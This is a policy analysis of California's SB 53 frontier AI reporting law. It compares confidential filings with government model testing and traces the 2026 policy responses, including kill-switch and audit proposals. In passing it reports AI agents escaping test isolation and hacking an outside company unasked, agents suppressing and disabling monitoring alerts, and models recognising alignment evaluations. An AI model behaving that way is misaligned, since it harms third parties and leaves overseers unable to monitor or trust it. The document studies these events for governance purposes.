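| Published analysis | First summary due January 2027 | First report due January 2028 | Mainly guidance and templates | Model evaluations and incident research | Model evaluations |
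| Can question a company's account | Only if the company cooperates | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, since August 2026 | By testing the model | By testing the model |

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty that could have supported CAISI's work. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require companies developing the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, which California later adopted. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

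In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems, and the department ran a pilot survey that year. The government has not published what companies sent, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything that developers had not already disclosed.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It would have required companies to report quarterly and to answer any follow-up questions from the bureau within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. Cal OES would have found the power to ask follow-up questions useful in 2026.

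The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The administration kept the testing institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and gave it a mission that stressed national security and American competitiveness. The institute continued to test companies' models.

A president can quickly cancel a reporting duty that rests on an executive order, and the reports then stop. The institute's trained testers and their working relationships with companies proved harder to discard, although a president could close the institute too. State laws are more durable than the federal duty was because only a state legislature, Congress or a court can remove them.

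### Access without publication

The federal government has since regained access to frontier models by another route. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

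Federal officials may therefore know more about unreleased models than any state does. The public can't judge whether they do, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. Refusing to describe the framework itself is harder to justify, because state legislators can't learn from federal tests without knowing what the tests cover or how officials decide that a model is safe enough to release.

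### Tests or filings?

Judging by the public record, governments have learned much more from testing and voluntary access than from mandated filings. But that record is skewed towards testing, because the British and American institutes date from 2023 and publish some of their results, while SB 53's reporting duty began in 2026 and its reports are confidential. Cal OES might have learned something important from a risk summary that nobody outside the agency has seen.

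Legal duties could correct some weaknesses in testing. A company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, or offer it too late to affect a release. Models also increasingly recognise tests. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Its good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

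Testing a model also cannot show how a company runs its operations. Examining OpenAI's models would not have revealed that on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm in June. Officials need records and interviews to learn such things, so they need either legal powers or an unusually open company.

Even so, testing can warn legislators earlier than incident reports can. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained that legislators heard about problems only after an incident and asked what would help beforehand. One company witness answered that evaluations were the best way to learn in advance what a model can do, and recommended funding tests on simulated versions of the state's most important networks. OpenAI's witness also supported requiring developers to report serious safety incidents, so the companies were not offering testing as a substitute for reports. California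 has expertise within the state at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that already builds test systems to measure how much an AI model helps an attacker.

Britain has skilled testers, but no law requires developers to report to them. California has a reporting law but very few people who could test a model. The EU is the only one of the three with both legal powers and a sizeable technical team, so it offers the best chance to find out whether filings become more useful when testers read them, though its powers are only four months old.

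### People who leave and people who arrive

Governments can also lose expertise when staff move to the companies they oversee. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Both company witnesses on the August panel, who now explain AI incidents to officials on behalf of the companies responsible, used to work in government cybersecurity. OpenAI's John Lindsay did so for nearly a decade in Britain, and Guru worked at the US cybersecurity agency.

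The author notes in the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues show contributors moving to government, AI companies and philanthropy. Chen went to Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, went to OpenAI. Two other contributors joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The group is too small to show a trend, but it includes one of the few people who helped design California's approach from the start.

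Companies gain technical skill from such hires, and someone who has worked on a reporting law also knows which of its terms are vague and what officials are likely to overlook. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may hesitate to ask its companies awkward questions.

People who join government from outside also bring knowledge with them. At METR, Chen read developers' frameworks and reviewed their risk reports, which taught him things he could not have learned at Cal OES. The UK institute recruited its research director, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. A government that refused to hire anyone with industry ties would have few qualified candidates, and people may be more willing to spend two years in public service if they can return to industry afterwards. Former officials who work at companies may also make those companies' reports clearer, because they know what government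 readers need.

This exchange serves the public better when an agency keeps more of its expertise after someone leaves. The UK institute can lose a researcher and still have more than 100 technical staff, along with its tests and past results. If Cal OES lost Chen, it might have nobody who had evaluated a frontier model. California could reduce that risk by hiring several specialists at once and having them write down how they assess each report. It could also temporarily bar them from working for developers whose confidential reports they had read, though a long ban would make the jobs harder to fill.

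## Has later policy used what the rules produced?

California began revising its frontier AI rules less than a year after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He cited events that companies, victims and journalists had made public, not reports submitted under the law. But a reporting law can improve later policy even if officials learn nothing from its reports. Officials may discover a gap in the law when an event falls outside it, and legislators may find it quicker to amend an existing law than to write a new one.

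### The September order

California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. As reasons for acting, the order cites "revelations" that people had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products, and that AI agents had got past companies' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It adds that many Americans, including some industry leaders, had responded by calling for slower development and stricter regulation. The order credits SB 53 with setting baseline requirements, but it mentions no incident report, risk summary or employee disclosure made under that law.

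Legislators had also been working from public sources. The first two sources in the California State Assembly's background paper for its August hearing are company announcements: Anthropic's April page on Project Glasswing (its effort to secure critical software) and OpenAI's July statement on the Hugging Face attack.

Newsom gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It had to consult Cal OES and national experts on at least four ideas:

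- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them the ones recently reported

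The last request is the clearest case of California learning from SB 53. In August, Cal OES had told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Five weeks later, the governor asked how to change the threshold to cover the attack.

SB 53 has its own procedure for updates, but Newsom did not wait for it. The Governor of California's announcement of the signing (2025) promised that the Department of Technology would recommend updates every year, based on outside views, technological developments and international standards, but did not list incident reports. The department's first recommendations and Cal OES's first summary of incidents are both due by 1 January 2027, six weeks after the deadline in Newsom's order. Waiting would have been hard to justify after so many break-ins, but California therefore started to revise the law before it had either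 document.

### Verifiers and auditors

Earlier in September, Newsom had signed two laws on independent checks of AI. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets up a system to certify independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety risks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until December 2027 to prepare for the auditors.

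The two laws create a supply of qualified verifiers but don't require frontier developers to hire them, which is why Newsom then asked about making verification compulsory.

SB 53's reports can't have inspired these laws, because legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, before SB 53 passed. The hacking incidents may have helped the bills pass. But legislators had known since 2025 that SB 53 lacked independent audits, because they had removed the audit requirement from it.

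### The November recommendations

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, who studies the governance of science and technology at Stanford; Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

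The report goes well beyond the questions in Newsom's order. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), which carried a CalMatters story, it recommends that California:

- set safety and security standards and have licensed auditors test models against them
- order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system
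- require more kinds of incident report, and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours
- protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle
- allow limits on the use of AI to design AI, and make developers disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI development

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the recommendations follow "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, but it gives no source for the count. Cal OES helped develop the report and holds the confidential filings, so those filings may have influenced the recommendations. But if the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold, most of these incidents probably did too, and companies would have had no duty to report them.

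The report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. This recommendation matches a problem raised in October, when Rif Saurous of METR, an outside evaluator, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. California learned this from people who had done voluntary reviews. It could not have learned it from SB 53, because the act requires no reviews.

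Other recommendations would fix parts of SB 53 that critics objected to when it passed. One such part is the whistleblower protections, from which legislators removed contractors days before the final vote. The present test for a large frontier developer depends on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers avoids the heaviest duties. The auditing non-profit AVERI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), welcomed a proposal to include any company that spends enough on AI research, whatever its revenue.

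The shorter deadline may matter less than the wider definition. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack the day after it identified its agents, so a 48-hour rule would not have sped up that disclosure. Only a wider definition could have covered the warning signs in May.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposals on incident reporting "very close to what I would've recommended", but warned that a lot depends on the legislation's details. For example, a few words in SB 53 requiring that an incident involve death or injury excluded most of the incidents of 2026.

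### What the attorney general cited

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit also cites two of OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance. He wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them.

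SB 53's confidential summaries should describe risks from agents used inside a company. OpenAI may have sent Cal OES the October finding before publishing it, but nobody has said so. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that he has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

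### Copying a law before its results

The best evidence that SB 53 influenced later law comes from New York and Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues say that it inspired similar frameworks in both states, and the incident categories those frameworks share with SB 53 leave little doubt that it did.

New York and Illinois adopted SB 53's design without knowing how it would perform. New York could not have learned from California's reports, because Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act before California's reporting duty began and signed the amendments aligning it with SB 53 within three months after it began. Illinois followed in July, six months before California's first summary of incidents was due.

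Reusing California's definitions saved New York and Illinois drafting work and spared companies three conflicting sets. It also spread California's narrow definition of an incident, and if California amends its definition, the other two states will have to decide whether to follow. Their improvements, such as the 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audits, came from legislators reaching different compromises on questions California's legislators had already debated, not from California's filings.

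### What companies and employees asked for

Twelve days after the August hearing, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Jackson Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This was a considerable shift, because OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The company may have changed its mind about the danger after its own agents attacked another firm. It may also have seen that stricter rules were coming and preferred ones that would also bind its competitors.

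In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them could see their employers' systems directly, so they didn't need state filings to form a view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build its successor.

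Some politicians want to go further. Mission Local reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause. On 3 September, Senator Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, jointly called for frontier companies to slow development. Wiener did not call for a pause, saying that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and modify open models, many of them developed overseas.

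The calls to pace AI development affected California's policy more visibly than any SB 53 filing did. Newsom cites them among the reasons for his order, and the November report recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) also describes the panic after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Critics who think modest rules legitimize the AI race can fairly say that public alarm, rather than the filings, put restraint on the state's agenda.

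Policy researchers drew more specific lessons from the same incidents. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of the incidents from researchers, companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Kara recommends that developers report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones.

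Kara also proposes that developers preserve specified data and make it easier to identify whose agent did something. Hugging Face could not identify whose agent was responsible when it first announced the attack. Under Kara's proposals, developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that they carry them out and share the lessons with other companies. Kara also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Lowering SB 53's threshold alone would leave out most of these proposals.

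According to the brief, OpenAI also notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, so the company's report on the German wiki was not the only notice they received about its agents. European officials may therefore have had more information than Californian ones. But the EU does not require independent investigations of such incidents or make developers routinely share what they learn, so notifying EU authorities does not by itself help anyone else.

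### A gap that legislators knew about

The August hearing was a useful public test of California's law. An official had to say whether the act covered a specific attack, and the answer embarrassed the state. Without a reporting law, legislators would still have heard about the attack, but nobody would have had to explain why it wasn't reportable.

Yet the explanation should have surprised few of the people who wrote the act. Legislators had limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, as a concession to the bill's opponents. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the act's thresholds when it passed. The state could have found the gap by testing the bill against a few hypothetical break-ins before a real one happened.

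The change in 2026 was mainly political. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". After the summer's attacks, that was no longer a good argument. Evidence that only persuades people to act on a known problem can still be valuable, but SB 53's defenders had promised a different benefit, that confidential reports would tell officials things they didn't know.

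### Would SB 1047 have caught the attack?

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because it gave the state several ways to act. The two texts support his view on incident reporting, though not conclusively.

California's SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of several listed ways, including a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Critical harms were mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from certain causes, and other harms of comparable gravity. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general.

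OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation and attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, so both of those routes seem to apply. Neither route required anyone to be injured or the agents to deceive OpenAI. A lawyer for OpenAI could still have argued that an attack with limited damage did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties. SB 53's deception category is hard to apply partly because it requires the same kind of judgment, but in SB 1047 that judgment was the main obstacle.

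| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Incidents without injury or damage | Covered if they raise the risk of critical harm | Only some deception of the developer | More incidents covered; Newsom's order asked for loss of control |
| Independent audits | Yearly from January 2026 | None | Compulsory, by licensed auditors |
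| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | No duty | Developer must show it can; state may order it |
| Limits on AI that designs AI | None | None | State may impose them |

Much of what California now proposes was in the bill Newsom vetoed. The main additions would let the state itself order a shutdown and control AI that designs AI.

A report under SB 1047 might not have reached officials in time. The deadline for reporting the attack itself would have fallen on about 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. An earlier report would have required OpenAI's leaders to recognise the significance of what the agents did in May, which they failed to do.

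The kill switch would probably have helped least. OpenAI was able to stop the agents in early July, but it chose to resume the test and then missed the attack.

Audits would have offered a better chance, because an auditor who examined OpenAI's safeguards early in 2026 might have found the poor monitoring that two employees reportedly warned executives about. The attorney general could then have read the unredacted audit. But the audits would have been due once a year from January 2026, so OpenAI's first might not have been finished by July. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who thinks the veto was a mistake, says only that California "could have started" to set up compulsory audits and require measures against loss of control.

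A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by, very roughly, two years. That estimate is fair for audits, because Illinois will become the first state to require them in January 2028, two years after SB 1047 would have. The veto delayed incident reporting by about one year, since SB 1047 would have taken effect in 2025 and SB 53 did so in 2026. The narrower definition has caused a longer delay, and California has still not replaced it.

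### The answers to Wiener

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said that critics were ignoring SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology's yearly advice supports her claim, but it covers only which models and developers the law applies to, and the legislature must pass any change. SB 1047, which Newsom rejected, would have been easier to update in two respects, because a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds and set audit requirements by regulation, with a board's approval.

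Later events have also weakened Newsom's original objection to SB 1047. In the Governor of California's veto announcement (2024), he complained that the bill took no account of whether a company deployed an AI system in a high-risk setting. But the research model that did most of the hacking was dangerous while OpenAI was still testing it, and OpenAI never deployed it.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator. He wants an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blames for the OpenAI incident. A national rule would be the same in every state and would cover companies that leave California. However, Congress did not pass a comprehensive law in the two years after the veto. Even if federal rules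 would be better, California was not necessarily right to go without its own in the meantime.

SB 53's narrow definition was a choice, since California had a broader one in a finished bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Nobody can know how SB 1047 would have fared, because companies might have challenged it in court and legislators might have weakened it before the audits began.

### Did the modest law delay stronger ones?

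Early evidence points against critics' expectation that SB 53 would satisfy legislators and make tougher rules harder to pass. In January 2026, less than a month after the law took effect, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier companies. The two bills on verifiers and auditors also remained under consideration, and Illinois added audits to its version of the law.

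The governor's conduct gives the critics some support. Gallegos answered questions about the vetoed bill by citing SB 53, as the critics had predicted politicians would do with a modest law. California also did not change its definition of an incident until AI agents had attacked outsiders. Without a law to cite, an official might have felt more pressure to act earlier, though that pressure was not enough to save SB 1047 in 2024.

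By autumn 2026, SB 53 was not stopping Newsom from seeking stronger rules. Eleven days before the first anniversary of signing it, he ordered work on a kill switch and independent verification. This one case disproves the claim that a modest law always blocks a stronger one, but it can't show what such laws usually do, because the summer's attacks would have put pressure on almost any government. Newsom also had personal reasons to look tough on AI companies, since many people expect him to run for president. A fairer test would be a year without alarming events, but California has had only a few such months, at the start of 2026.

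### Did it make stronger laws easier to pass?

SB 53's defenders can reasonably argue that California can build on the act. It already defines frontier developers, sets up an office to receive reports and lets the attorney general impose fines. Legislators can extend the list of incidents or protect contractors by amending a few clauses. The proposed verifiers would have documents to check, because companies must already write safety frameworks and risk assessments. Ziosi and colleagues call the act a "critical first step", but say California must still ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

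SB 53 helps much less with the larger proposals. It contains no safety standards, shutdown power or limits on AI research for legislators to amend, so they will have to write these from scratch or go back to SB 1047. SB 1047 could have supplied definitions too, so although SB 53 may have saved months of drafting, California could probably have acted without it.

It might also have made companies less hostile to regulation. OpenAI fought SB 1047 and later asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after admitting to the Hugging Face attack. The attack seems a likelier cause of the change than OpenAI's finding, in its first half-year under the act, that it could live with a modest law.

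None of the stronger proposals is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) says he did not name them, but it points to two senators with proposals. On 20 October, before the report came out, Josh Becker announced a bill to pace AI development. McNerney wants to set safety standards and require evaluations. Newsom plans another executive order so that agencies can start preparing for laws he thinks could pass within months.

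The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to begin work on "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers in January. The first summaries of SB 53's incident and employee reports are due the same month. If the summaries contain more than a count of reports, legislators could use the law's official output for the first time as they decide what companies must report next.
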